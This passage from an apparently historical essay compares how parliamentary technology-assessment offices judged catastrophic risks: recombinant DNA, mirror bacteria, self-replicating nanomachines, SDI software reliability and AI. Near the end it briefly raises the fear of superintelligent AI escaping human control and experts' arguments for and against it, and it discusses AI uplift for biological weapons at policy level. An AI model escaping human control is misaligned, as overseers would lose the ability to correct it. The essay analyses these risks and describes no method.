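By 1981, the NIH guidelines prohibited six kinds of experiment, including work with genes for certain toxins and the deliberate release of organisms carrying recombinant DNA, although scientists could apply for exceptions. Five other kinds were exempt, and the rest required some combination of secure laboratories, graded from P1 to P4, and weakened organisms that would probably die outside them. NIH had relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. Researchers could do about 85% of the permitted experiments at the lowest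 levels of containment, and after a revision in November 1980 about 97% needed no federal registration or review.

OTA approved of the guidelines, calling them a "comprehensive, flexible, and nonburdensome" way of handling the physical risks of research. But it also gave an example of an omission that central review had caught. An applicant had failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin, and NIH's advisory committee turned the application down because one of its members happened to know the species. For most experiments, catching such an omission would now depend on a local committee having someone equally well informed.

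OTA could not tell how well scientists obeyed the rules. It knew of three violations, none of which had threatened health or the environment, and said the small number could mean either that the system worked or that people were not reporting violations. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among the younger researchers.

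The advisory committee initially drew its members from molecular biology and related fields and lacked experts in epidemiology or infectious disease. OTA reported that only a few of these early members were working with recombinant DNA, but its source was Elizabeth Kutter, who had been a member at the time and also sat on the advisory panel for OTA's study. Kutter may well have been right, but relying on her was a weak way to answer a charge of conflict of interest.

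OTA was more worried about industry. Companies without NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines, although NIH invited them to register their projects and submit plans for cultures of more than 10 litres. The advisory committee had backed compulsory compliance in May 1979, by nine votes to six with six abstentions, but the health secretary, Joseph Califano, went ahead with a voluntary system. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee would seem to approve industrial projects without any authority over them.

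The details supported King's criticism. The committee had reviewed industrial applications since September 1979 but had no expert in fermentation, the process companies would use, until January 1981. Companies could withhold information as trade secrets. Their own safety committees checked their factories, and NIH could not punish companies that broke the rules.

OTA found no evidence that any company had violated the guidelines. It thought companies had reason to comply because courts would probably use the guidelines as a standard in negligence cases and a scandal could bring legislation. Newer companies might feel less pressure, it thought, since they were founded after the years when a law seemed inevitable. OTA also noted that lawsuits could not properly compensate the victims of a catastrophe that bankrupted the company responsible. Because a company can lose only what it owns, it also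 has too little reason to guard against a disaster that would cost far more.

### The options for Congress

In the opening chapter, *Summary*, OTA set out eight policy options for dealing with the risks of genetic engineering.

| Option | Argument in favour | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| A. Leave policy to NIH and the regulatory agencies | No known harm so far, and agencies can adapt | No uniform federal response; commercial risks may be missed |
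| B. Require a report on the agencies' powers and intentions | Full consideration and faster decisions | Agencies are already studying the matter, and case-by-case decisions may be easier |
| C. Monitor all recombinant DNA work for some years | Data on compliance and on any delayed harm | Paperwork for scientists, companies and government |
| D. Make the NIH guidelines binding on everyone | Ends doubts about voluntary compliance | NIH promotes research and is not a regulator |
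| E. Require an impact statement and approval before any deliberate release | Someone studies the consequences first | Cost could discourage useful organisms |
| F. Regulate all genetic engineering, from research to production | Closes legal gaps and covers other techniques | Limited risks may not justify the burden |
| G. Make NIH withdraw its guidelines | Frees money and staff | Some experiments still need bans or containment |
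| H. Consider rules for all hazardous microbes, engineered or not | An emerging issue | Outside the scope of the study |

The list was fair in that it ran from repeal to full regulation and OTA did not favour any option. Several options would have reduced the chance of an extreme accident, though OTA presented them mainly as ways to fill gaps in the law. Option C came closest to a plan for a danger that nobody could yet measure. It would have expired after a fixed period, but OTA did not suggest any finding that should lead Congress to tighten or relax the rules.

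Option H deserved more than one sentence of discussion, because OTA had found that no federal agency regulated the possession or use of microbes, except those highly dangerous to animals and those crossing state lines. A laboratory could therefore face stricter rules for a mild engineered bacterium than for a deadly natural one.

*Promise and challenge of genetics*, published in the Christian Science Monitor in April 1981, probably reassured its readers. It reported that OTA had found the early fears of escaped microbes mostly ill-founded. It also noted that the guidelines did not bind industry and suggested that Congress might want to legislate. Its account of OTA's finding was fair, but slightly stronger than OTA's statement that the initial concerns about laboratory hazards "appear to have been overstated".

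### Releasing engineered organisms on purpose

By the late 1980s, companies wanted to release engineered organisms into fields, which made the question of escape irrelevant. Researchers had proposed testing bacteria altered to protect crops from frost in 1982. The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988) examined such field tests at the request of two House committees.

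OTA saw reasons for caution but "no cause for alarm". It thought that, with adequate review, none of the small field tests likely in the next several years would cause a widespread or difficult-to-control environmental problem. It considered an introduced organism more likely to die out early and fail to do what it was released to do. OTA did not give a probability for a serious ecological disaster. It expressed likelihood in phrases such as "small but real", its description of the chance that an organism would survive and multiply in a new environment.

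OTA stated that these conclusions covered about the next five years and mostly small trials. It accepted that larger commercial uses might raise new questions and that widespread problems could emerge later. These limits made the judgement easier to defend, but they excluded much of what would worry someone who feared a catastrophe, since a slow or rare ecological effect might not appear in a small plot within five years.

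OTA hoped to learn about commercial use from the trials, because greenhouse studies were poor predictors. If small tests revealed no significant concerns, it saw "no scientific reason" not to seek experience on a larger scale. This approach is sensible for common problems, but trials without problems are weak evidence that rare ones won't occur. Even 100 trials without an accident would be compatible with an accident rate of almost 3% per trial, at the usual 95% confidence level. The trials would also need to resemble the later uses in the ways that affect risk.

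OTA also wanted Congress to consider the drawbacks of regulating too much, and to compare new organisms with the technologies they would replace, such as chemical pesticides, rather than ask how to reduce the risk to zero. It suggested lighter review for some categories, including organisms nearly identical to ones already approved and those with no genetic material from a potential pathogen. The comparison is more useful when both technologies cause similar kinds of harm than when one of them might, very occasionally, cause something much worse and irreversible.

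### From gene technology to synthetic biology in Europe

West Germany's parliament took up gene technology before it had a technology assessment office. From 1984 to 1987 it ran an inquiry commission, a body in which members of parliament and outside experts agree on recommendations. The commission's title referred to both the opportunities and the risks of the technology. Unlike OTA, the commission could recommend what the law should be.

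Later European work turned to synthetic biology, in which researchers try to design biological parts and systems or redesign existing ones. *Synthetic biology*, from the British office POST, outlined the possible applications, risks and policy options. While planning its own study, Germany's office, TAB, asked outside experts to examine how synthetic biology might change biological hazards in laboratories, industry and medicine. The resulting report, *Synthetic biology* (Sauter, Albrecht and colleagues 2015), was far longer than POST's, at 333 pages, and the German parliament published it as an official paper, *Synthetische Biologie* (Deutscher Bundestag 2016).

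The Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) at the Austrian Academy of Sciences monitors future topics for Austria's parliament. In a note on artificial life, ITA (2017) said it was unclear whether completely new organisms would be feasible in the medium term. It expected researchers to modify existing organisms instead, for example by weakening viruses for use in vaccines.

### Misuse becomes the main subject

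TAB's most recent report on biotechnology is mainly about deliberate misuse, which OTA had treated in a few paragraphs. The Bundestag's defence committee started the project, and the research committee approved the result in July 2026. According to the committee's foreword in Deutscher Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the main concern was that AI might enable non-specialists and non-state groups to make dangerous biological agents.

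TAB's English summary, *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, said that an entirely new pathogen, such as a pandemic virus, could have the most far-reaching consequences because countermeasures would be lacking or would arrive late. TAB judged it improbable that people without significant laboratory experience could make a pandemic virus from synthetic DNA. It gave no numerical probability and said that nobody could reliably assess how the situation might change.

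TAB cited tests in which various AI language models outscored human experts on written questions about relevant biology, sometimes by a wide margin. It also cited studies that compared people given access to these models with people using ordinary internet searches. The results were mixed, and outsiders could rarely check them because the researchers often withheld the tasks and data for security reasons. In a more recent study, students with little or no background in biology did much better on written biology questions when they used several models together, and sometimes matched the experts.

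In the first large trial of laboratory work, models from mid-2025 helped inexperienced undergraduates no more than ordinary internet tools did with basic tasks involved in producing a relatively simple virus. The trial is better evidence about practical skill than any written test, but it studied beginners, and the models were about a year old when the committee approved the report. TAB left open what newer models might do, or how much they might help someone with a doctorate in biology.

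TAB also broke the danger into steps: planning, obtaining or making the agent, producing it in quantity and delivering it. Unlike OTA's chain, TAB's describes a deliberate attack, and TAB pointed out that an attacker need not complete every step. In 1984, members of the Rajneesh sect made hundreds of people ill by putting salmonella on restaurant food, without any sophisticated delivery system. AI can help with some steps and not others, so a large improvement at one step may matter little for a complicated weapon but a good deal for a simple one.

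Even without a probability, TAB thought the possible consequences and the uncertainty made further precautions necessary. Its policy options included compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA across the European Union, controlled access to powerful biological design models, and support for the Biological Weapons Convention. It warned that restricting access to the models could hold back medical research and the development of countermeasures.

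TAB also suggested an "if-then" strategy, in which an expert panel would help reassess the risks regularly and the authorities would tighten or relax measures depending on the findings. This goes further than OTA's temporary monitoring. But TAB's summary does not specify which findings should lead to a change, so the Bundestag would still have to agree on them, preferably before anyone had a stake in the outcome.

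### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but natural cells use only one form of each. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, would be built entirely from the opposite forms. The main fear is that the immune defences of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise them, so they could spread with little to stop them.

The warnings about mirror life came from scientists, some of whom had been drawn to the work themselves. *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, in The Scientist, reports that researchers did not call for bans often or lightly, but thought that work towards mirror life should stop unless compelling evidence showed that the risks were acceptable. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that participants at a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology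 also signed a statement against mirror life, and that several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating it.

These scientists placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, as OTA had thought appropriate for recombinant DNA. They did not ask for proof that mirror bacteria could never cause harm, which nobody could provide. Their position is also easier to accept than a general ban on genetic engineering would have been in 1981, because researchers would give up one distant goal and continue most of their work.

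In Britain, advice came from the government side. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, chaired a meeting of experts in January 2025. The notes, published in June as UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025), represent the participants' combined views and are not government policy. The experts wanted a clear distinction between mirror components, such as individual proteins that might be useful in medicine, and anything that can copy itself. *Mirror life* notes that people use the term for both. A legislature could use this distinction without knowing how likely a disaster is. It could leave research on the molecules alone and require special permission before anyone tried to build a cell that reproduces, because a mistake after that point might be impossible to undo.

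## What the offices wrote about nanotechnology

The most extreme fear about nanotechnology, like the fear of mirror bacteria, is mainly a fear of something that could reproduce. Nanotechnology is a loose name for work with structures smaller than about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Most of it concerns fairly ordinary products such as computer chips, coatings and sunscreen. The fear arose from a much more ambitious proposal, molecular manufacturing, which the offices treated very differently.

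### Machines that copy themselves

The American engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea in a 1981 article and a popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. He imagined programmable machines the size of molecules, which he called assemblers, building objects by putting atoms in chosen places. The main reason to think this is possible is that living cells do something similar when they use instructions stored in DNA to make proteins.

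A single assembler would be far too small to make anything useful in a reasonable time, so a factory would need enormous numbers of them. The quickest way to get them would be to have assemblers build more assemblers. If each took an hour to copy itself, one machine would become about 1,000 after ten hours and about a trillion after 40. The growth would stop only when the machines ran out of energy or materials, or somebody stopped them.

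If machines that could use living things as raw material operated outside a factory, they might consume everything alive and leave what people came to call "gray goo". Drexler expected great benefits from assemblers but wrote that they would allow people "to remake our world or to destroy it".

For the disaster to happen, assemblers would have to work outdoors, find energy and materials in soil or plants, and have complete instructions for copying themselves. Somebody would have to build such machines and release them, by accident or on purpose. An office could have examined these steps one at a time, as OTA had done for recombinant DNA.

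### Two pages in a report about microchips

OTA discussed molecular manufacturing in a two-page box in *Miniaturization Technologies* (1991), a study mainly of silicon chips, sensors and American competitiveness. OTA used the phrase "molecular machines" instead of "nanotechnology", explaining that people also used "nanotechnology" for very small electronics and sensors, so readers often met Drexler's ideas alongside technologies that were much closer to completion. The distinction was useful, but later reports did not always keep to it.

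Drexler was one of 15 participants in the workshop OTA held for the study in February 1991, and he also reviewed the report. Other reviewers included Ralph Merkle of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, who shared many of Drexler's hopes, and Rolf Landauer of IBM. OTA therefore heard directly from the leading proponents. Most of the other outside advisers were experts in electronics, materials and sensors. They could judge whether anyone was close to building an assembler, but were less obviously qualified to judge whether one could survive and multiply in a field. Two people from OTA's biology programme also reviewed the report, but the box does not analyse that question.

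OTA reported proponents' claims that molecular machines might make "everything from hamburgers to spaceships", clean up pollution and provide almost limitless computing power. In its only sentence on how the worst case might happen, OTA reported their claims that the machines might also lead to weapons more powerful than nuclear bombs, or copy themselves uncontrollably and reduce the Earth to gray goo.

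The box has more about the obstacles to building such machines. The only tools that could move single atoms were instruments such as the scanning tunnelling microscope, which works with a very fine tip close to a surface. IBM researchers had used one to spell the company's name in xenon atoms, but nobody had yet made even a simple molecule this way. Heat and radiation would easily disturb such small machines, and people would need a way to connect them to larger equipment to program them. These were good reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't help much in judging what a finished machine could do outside a laboratory.

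OTA then looked for published criticism. Its staff searched for articles that cited either Drexler's 1981 article or an earlier talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, and examined them for arguments on both sides. They found little published criticism, although many researchers had told OTA they were sceptical. Citing a paper by Landauer, OTA suggested that scientists may be reluctant to denounce new ideas in print.

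This search was sensible, and OTA was right not to treat the silence as agreement. But the search would have missed a critic who cited only *Engines of Creation*, or who attacked the idea without citing either text. OTA could also have asked some of the sceptics to write down their objections. Congress needed to hear from the chemists and physicists who thought the whole idea absurd, but the box doesn't name any of them or give their arguments.

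The forecasts have the same weakness. Proponents expected molecular machine technology in 10 to 30 years, while others predicted anything from centuries to "never". OTA also reported that the earliest prediction for a protoassembler, a molecular machine able to make other molecular machines, was 5 to 10 years, citing a personal communication from Drexler in March 1991. OTA did not say who had answered "never", how many people agreed, or whether they thought the machines were impossible or just not worth the trouble. A member of Congress could therefore see that opinions differed widely but had little basis for preferring one to another.

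OTA pointed out that being possible under the laws of nature does not make something an existing technology. Its examples were steam-powered computers and interstellar travel, which may both be possible but do not exist. In 1991, work on molecular machines consisted of concepts and computer models, and no federal agency had received a research proposal to develop the machines.

### A milestone for reconsidering regulation

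Several analysts had proposed a framework for government regulation because they feared accidents or abuse. OTA replied that regulation "at this stage would be premature", might hamper research and would have uncertain advantages. It added that the few researchers in the relevant fields already knew about the concern. That last point is rather weak, since people who know about a danger may still do nothing about it. The rest is persuasive, because Congress would have struggled to write rules for a machine that nobody knew how to build, and restricting the underlying research would have meant restricting a good deal of chemistry and materials science.

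But OTA also advised a deeper analysis if developments brought the technology closer to reality, and suggested that the first protoassembler "might be an appropriate milestone" for Congress to reconsider regulation. The 1981 report on genetics had contained no review trigger this specific.

The trigger is useful when experts disagree about dates. Someone who expects a protoassembler in ten years and someone who thinks one will never appear can both accept a promise to act if it does. The sceptic gives up nothing by agreeing, and Congress doesn't have to decide who is right.

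The main fault of using a protoassembler as the warning sign is that it comes late. A machine that can build other molecular machines might also be able to copy itself, so the warning could come at the same time as the dangerous ability. A new OTA study, and then legislation, would probably take several years. Whether that delay mattered would depend on how hard it was to turn a protoassembler into something that could survive outdoors, which OTA had not examined.

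OTA could have found earlier signs in its list of obstacles. Donald Eigler of IBM had told it that it was reasonable to expect someone to make a simple molecule with a probe in the near term. A programmable device that made many different molecules would have been a bigger step, and one that made some of its own parts a bigger step still. Any of these could have prompted another study, though none would have justified regulation. Early signs like these will produce some false alarms, but each would waste only a few months of analysis.

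Nobody had the job of watching for the milestone, either. OTA closed in 1995, before the end of the period in which Drexler thought a protoassembler might appear. A company or military laboratory might also have kept the achievement secret. A trigger needs an organisation to watch for the event, a duty to report it, and a rough idea of what lawmakers would do next.

Smith (1998), in *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, mistakenly wrote that OTA had recommended a policy framework to deal with accidents and abuse. OTA had only reported that other people wanted one. Smith also doubted that it was wise to wait for a working assembler, because the recent cloning of adult sheep had surprised people who thought they knew how fast biology was advancing.

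Smith's thesis describes a better next step, which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, proposed in 1995. RAND wanted an objective group of chemists, physicists, engineers, computer scientists and biotechnology experts to find out whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Their study would have supplied the criticism that OTA couldn't find in print. RAND mostly wanted to speed up useful research and prevent surprises from foreign competitors, but a feasibility study would have been equally useful to somebody worried about gray goo.

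### Britain's concern with competitiveness

Five years after OTA's box, Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology published a 44-page report and a four-page summary on the same broad subject. The summary, *Making it in Miniature* (1996), is about whether Britain was keeping up with other countries. It reproduces a ranking, prepared for the German research ministry, that put Japan and the United States clearly ahead and Britain behind Germany. Forecasts of the world nanotechnology market in 2000 ranged from 20 billion to more than 100 billion ECU, the unit that preceded the euro.

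POST was especially concerned that the government's Technology Foresight programme, which guided research funding, had barely mentioned nanotechnology. Existing support schemes were ending, and scientists faced "an uphill struggle for funding". The options were to reassess nanotechnology's importance, encourage work across disciplines, or set up a new national programme.

The summary does not mention self-replication, Drexler or any hazard. It comes closest when it notes that new microscopes might make it possible to move and place objects on the atomic scale. If the full report discussed runaway machines, POST did not think them worth mentioning to members who read only the summary. The press took the same message from it, and *Make a bigger fuss over making the tiny things, urges POST* (Patel, 1996), in the Times Higher Education, covered markets, funding and proposed research centres.

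POST's choice of subject was reasonable, because Parliament had to make a decision about money but not about assemblers. However, Drexler's forecasts had reached the general press. *Miniature musings* (1996), published in the Indian magazine Down To Earth that September, cited Scientific American and reported the prediction that factories smaller than a pinhead would be making microwave ovens by 2020. A member who had read something similar would have benefited from two sentences on what Drexler proposed and why most scientists doubted it. OTA had already reported the idea without endorsing it.

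### Germany examines the visions

By 2003 far more people had heard of gray goo. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in an essay in Wired magazine that people should stop developing robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, partly because self-copying creations might destroy the biosphere. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a German newspaper, printed months of argument about the essay. Meanwhile, TAB, the German office, had begun a full study of nanotechnology, which it said all the parties on the Bundestag's research committee had suggested.

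*Nanotechnologie* (Paschen, Coenen and colleagues, 2003) devoted one of its ten chapters to visions of the future. The chapter described Drexler's ideas, the institute he founded to promote them, the groups that hoped to overcome death through technology, and the science fiction that had made all this popular. It also covered promises of world peace and universal prosperity by the end of the century, made by people around the US government's own nanotechnology programme. Paschen and colleagues called such promises a strategy of "hope and hype", which could attract students and money but could also raise expectations too high and make the frightening stories popular along with the hopeful ones.

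They also noticed that Joy shared Drexler's basic assumptions about what the technology could do. This is awkward for anyone who used the more extravagant promises to raise money, because if self-copying assemblers are impossible, they can produce neither gray goo nor the promised abundance.

Paschen and colleagues reported several arguments against the danger. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought gray goo was an impossible and childish fantasy. Others argued that it would be a very long time, if ever, before robots combined the three abilities they would need: moving around in nature, recognising chemically complex surroundings, and copying themselves. Merkle said that artificial systems would be much less adaptable than living organisms. The inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested designing nanorobots so that people could switch them all off from one place.

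The argument about the three abilities is the most useful of these because it rests on things researchers could check. Merkle's point makes an accident seem less likely, since a machine that depends on a carefully controlled factory would probably stop working outside it. Kurzweil's switch would also help with accidents, but someone who wanted to do harm could leave it out. Smalley's standing gives his verdict weight, but the chapter doesn't explain the chemistry behind it, so members of the Bundestag had to take it on trust.

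Despite this sceptical tone, Paschen and colleagues recommended that the government fund studies of whether the visions were technically feasible. They added in a section on military security that if nobody could prove Drexler's and Joy's visions scientifically untenable, further precautions would be necessary, such as a ban on producing nanotechnological systems that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

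The proposed ban put the burden of proof on the people who dismissed the danger, whereas OTA had advised waiting until somebody built a protoassembler. Read strictly, the test is too demanding, because scientists can rarely prove that nobody will ever make something. But the ban was also very narrow, and would have left every existing product and almost all research alone. It referred to the ability to multiply in nature, which is much closer to the danger than OTA's protoassembler. Banning something that nobody can build, and that few people have a good reason to build, does little harm. The proposal lacked a date by which the studies should report, or a body to decide whether they had succeeded.

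Most readers probably never saw this proposal. The English summary, *Nanotechnology* (2003), leaves it out and says that security problems such as self-replicating nanobots "may seem less urgent". The German text also omits it from the closing recap of the chapter on what the government should do. A legislator who read only these summaries would have concluded that TAB regarded gray goo as a problem of public communication.

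TAB's staff had mixed feelings about examining the horror stories about nanotechnology. Paschen and colleagues thought that a critical examination would help people discuss nanotechnology rationally, even if it made the stories more popular at first, but that it would take time and money away from problems that seemed more pressing, such as the effects of tiny particles on health. Coenen, who co-wrote the report, later added in *Nanofuturismus* that feasibility studies might backfire, because if the results were hard to follow, the public might notice only that serious scientists were discussing Drexler's ideas. That risk is real, but it is a reason to write the results clearly rather than avoid the question, since an office that avoids it can't give its parliament an answer.

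### From replicators to particles

The more pressing problem was that companies were already selling products containing nanoparticles. In 2003 there was little evidence about these either. Paschen and colleagues said that concern about inhaling nanoparticles rested mainly on analogy with studies of ultrafine particles, such as those in traffic fumes. Carbon nanotubes, which are long and thin, might behave like asbestos fibres in the lungs. Hardly anything was known about how nanoparticles spread in the environment.

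Still, researchers could investigate these questions with existing methods, and legislators could use existing laws to act on the answers. Paschen and colleagues checked whether the German rules on chemicals, medicines, food, cosmetics, workplaces and air quality would each catch a problem. Limits on fine dust, for example, are set by weight, but the harm that nanoparticles do to the airways may depend more on their surface area. Dividing a spherical particle 1,000 nanometres across into 100-nanometre spheres produces 1,000 particles with the same total weight but ten times the surface area. Dust could therefore meet the legal limit and still be considerably more harmful than the limit was meant to allow.

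The European Parliament's STOA panel concentrated on particles. Its NanoSafety project ran from March 2010 to June 2011 (EPTA, *STOA-NanoSafety*) and led to a 127-page report, *Nanosafety* (Fleischer, 2012). Torsten Fleischer had also worked on the TAB study. The project examined strategies for managing the risks of manufactured nanomaterials and communicating about them (Schwarzkopf, 2012). Nearly a decade after TAB's report, the effects on health and the environment were still very uncertain, and the usual methods for assessing toxicity and exposure were difficult to apply.

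POST's 2017 briefing, *Risk Assessment of Nanomaterials*, describes a similar position. More than 1,800 known products contained engineered nanomaterials. There were some signs of potential risks, but too little long-term evidence, and researchers had trouble applying laboratory results to the real world. The materials also came in so many forms that regulators wanted to group them rather than test each one separately. POST consulted university researchers, regulators and trade bodies, many of whom would have to enforce or comply with any rules that followed. The briefing dealt with a practical problem, as Britain would soon need its own rules after leaving the European Union.

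The offices chose to focus on the risk from nanoparticles because it was measurable, but it turned out to be hard to measure. Researchers still made progress. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, in *EC Environment DG Publishes Report on Assessing the Environmental Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials*, summarised a European Commission report of August 2017, which found that particles are not more toxic merely because they are so small, although small and large ones can differ notably. Tests had corrected an early worry and left regulators with the narrower task of finding the materials that do behave differently. There was no comparable progress on gray goo, and the arguments of 2003 were much the same as those of 1991.

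The offices were probably right to give particles most of their attention, because people were already breathing them in and putting them on their skin. An extra month of work on particles could improve a rule that protected someone, while the same month spent on assemblers might have produced only another range of possible arrival dates that included "never". Nordmann's complaint about wasted ethical attention has some force in cases like this.

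However, the particle studies, such as those on whether titanium dioxide in sunscreen damages cells, had no bearing on the older question of whether a machine could copy itself in a field. Because both subjects were called nanotechnology, a member who read in 2017 that early fears about nano-sized particles had been exaggerated could easily suppose that somebody had also checked the fear about runaway machines. Most scientists who commented were sceptical of that fear, and they may well have been right, but none of these offices published the feasibility study that TAB had asked for or took responsibility for tracking OTA's milestone. To keep both under review, each later report needed only a paragraph saying that the machines did not exist, which advance would change the assessment, and who was watching for it.

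## What the offices wrote about artificial intelligence before 2023

Unlike molecular manufacturing, artificial intelligence already existed when the offices wrote about it, though at first in a weak form. OTA examined the field in 1985 in a wider study of computer and communications research. After about 25 years of work, the field had just produced its first commercial products. These included expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning in a narrow field, such as lung disease), programs that answered database queries in English, and vision systems for robots.

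OTA worried mainly that hype would lead companies and the military to expect too much of AI again, and that funders would then abandon a young science. AI had already gone through several waves of optimism, which faded when ideas that worked on small problems became impossibly slow on realistic ones. Even Alan Turing and John von Neumann, two founders of computing, had expected machines to match or surpass the human intellect within a short time.

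The military plans also raised the possibility of more serious harm. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to spend $600 million over five years on computing for unmanned vehicles, an automated assistant for pilots, and software to help commanders manage a battle. OTA noted that success would require scientific breakthroughs, which could not be scheduled. It mentioned dependence on automated systems and the risk of their failure among the social effects of AI, and asked how far scientists were responsible for the effects of what they created. A footnote cited an account of the recombinant DNA controversy.

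### Software that nobody could test in a real war

Three years later OTA assessed an automated system on which millions of lives might depend, President Reagan's missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Congress had asked whether it was feasible, and had specifically asked about the software. Even the first version would have had to coordinate hundreds of satellites, track hundreds of thousands of objects and attack thousands of targets. People would set the level of alert, but once a battle began the computers would choose the weapons and targets. Little of this depended on AI, but advanced AI raises the same problem of machines that act too fast for people to supervise and that nobody can test in the conditions that matter most.

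In *SDI* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) judged that there was a "significant probability (i.e., one large enough to take seriously)" that the missile defense system would "suffer a catastrophic failure" on "the first (and presumably only) time" anyone used it in a real war. OTA defined a catastrophic failure as a fall to 10% or less of expected performance, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary. A system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000.

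OTA based this on how software fails. Engineers often describe a machine's reliability by the average time between failures, which works well for parts that wear out independently. Software instead fails whenever certain inputs trigger a mistake in the program, and a spare copy will fail in the same way. Engineers find most of these mistakes through long use of the system. People who worked on AT&T's telephone switches told Congress that, even after rigorous testing, new software had about one error per thousand lines when it entered the network.

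OTA then listed seven features of large systems that had proved dependable, such as long use, a predictable environment, stable requirements and failures that did little harm. The telephone network had all seven. The missile defence lacked five, and nobody could judge the other two until there was a design. Simulated battles would help, but engineers had no real nuclear war to check the simulations against, and the Soviet Union would choose countermeasures that the engineers had not prepared for. Responding to each new countermeasure would also mean changing the software, which might introduce new mistakes.

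OTA named experts who disagreed. David Parnas, a computer scientist on the study's advisory panel, thought that nobody could build software for the shield that people could trust. Frederick Brooks, an equally eminent computer scientist, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why existing methods could not produce it. The officials in charge of SDI said that the problems were manageable and that the military had deployed other systems, including the Minuteman missile, without testing them completely. OTA pointed out that Soviet planners could not be certain the shield would fail, so it might deter an attack even if it would not have worked.

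This was much better than OTA's treatment of molecular manufacturing three years later, which neither named the sceptics nor gave their arguments. Here, a member of Congress could see who disagreed and why. But the phrase "large enough to take seriously" was too vague, since it could mean 5% or 50%. A shield with a 5% chance of collapse might still be worth having, but few people would rely on one with a 50% chance. OTA was probably right that no data could support a precise figure, but it could have told Congress whether it thought failure was more likely than not.

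Others drew their own conclusions about OTA's finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure* said OTA had found "a very good chance" of such a failure, which sounds much higher than OTA's own wording. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* put the finding under the heading "Incorrect Assertions".

The options OTA gave Congress were mostly about when to develop and deploy the system, from starting almost at once to returning to the modest research programme that preceded Reagan's speech. None depended on what testing showed about the software. But OTA also reported that some software developers, unsure whether the job was possible, suggested building the system in stages, testing each stage as realistically as they could, and abandoning the attempt if they could not show that the system was trustworthy. OTA warned that this could be expensive, because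 the country would have to keep its alternatives open. The plan would still have given Congress a reason to stop, even if members had not agreed beforehand on the odds of success.

OTA's spending figures were useful for the same reason. They showed that the SDI office had put $3.1 million of about $276 million for battle management, or roughly 1%, into hardware and software that keeps working after something fails. Congress could have increased that amount regardless of which expert it believed.

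The Defense Department refused to release three chapters on how an enemy might defeat the system, so OTA printed their contents pages and summarised their conclusions without the supporting analysis. OTA complained that withholding the chapters stifled debate at home and hid nothing that potential enemies didn't already know.

### France sets out to demystify AI

By the mid-2010s, people had begun to worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and might escape human control. The French office, OPECST, studied AI at the request of the Senate's economic affairs committee. In March 2017 it unanimously adopted the resulting report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence") (de Ganay and Gillot 2017). De Ganay and Gillot came from opposing parties, as is usual for OPECST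 reports.

De Ganay and Gillot's *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, an English summary, concluded that superintelligence was not a risk in the short to medium term. It described the reality of the long-term threat as "uncertain" and the idea that the threat was imminent, which several media figures had spread, as "just a fantasy".

De Ganay and Gillot argued mainly that the case for alarm was weak. They traced the public's fears to an open letter of January 2015, signed by 700 researchers and entrepreneurs, and complained that the letter had no scientific basis or serious argument. They also pointed out that many past hopes for AI had ended in disappointment.

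Although a list of signatures is not an argument, longer arguments were available by then, including a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, and the summary does not address them. Past disappointments in AI are a good reason to distrust any confident prediction of a date, including a distant one. De Ganay and Gillot also described progress in AI as "exponential", which makes it harder to be sure about the medium term, and they did not say how many years they meant by that.

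OTA had treated the lack of evidence about missile defence software as a reason for concern, but de Ganay and Gillot used the lack of evidence about superintelligence to reassure people. The difference is partly defensible, since Congress was considering a particular system with a known purpose and France had no comparable system to consider. It is still odd to call a threat uncertain in the long run and propose nothing to reduce the uncertainty.

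The first of de Ganay and Gillot's 15 proposals was to avoid excessive legal constraints on AI research, and to make any legal framework European or international rather than national. The last was to be vigilant about "extravagant and alarmist uses" of the idea of AI. Others included a charter for AI and robotics, a national ethics institute, more teaching and public information campaigns. Their proposals therefore treated extreme danger mainly as a mistaken belief to correct. They called for continuous monitoring of the technologies and their uses, but did not name any development that should make Parliament reconsider. OPECST later wrote a second report on the subject at the request of the leaders of both houses.

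### Four essays for the European Parliament

The European Parliament's STOA panel, by contrast, had experts debate AI at a workshop in October 2017. The Parliament had passed a resolution on civil law rules for robots that February, and María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish member, wanted a debate on whether people could be optimistic about AI. *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017) reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker opened the workshop with a lecture arguing that humanity had every reason for optimism in general. Four speakers from different disciplines then discussed AI.

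The speakers turned their talks into papers, which STOA published the following March as *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2018). There is also a Spanish edition, *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018).

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, thought the idea of AI as an existential threat was science fiction, and offered three "laws" to explain why. The first is that intelligence develops only under pressure from difficult and varied problems, so a machine will become only as intelligent as people force it to be. A program that reads number plates will not start improving itself in other ways. The second is that every kind of problem needs its own structure. Bentley cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no algorithm outperforms all others on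 all problems, and concluded that adding more computing power would not be enough.

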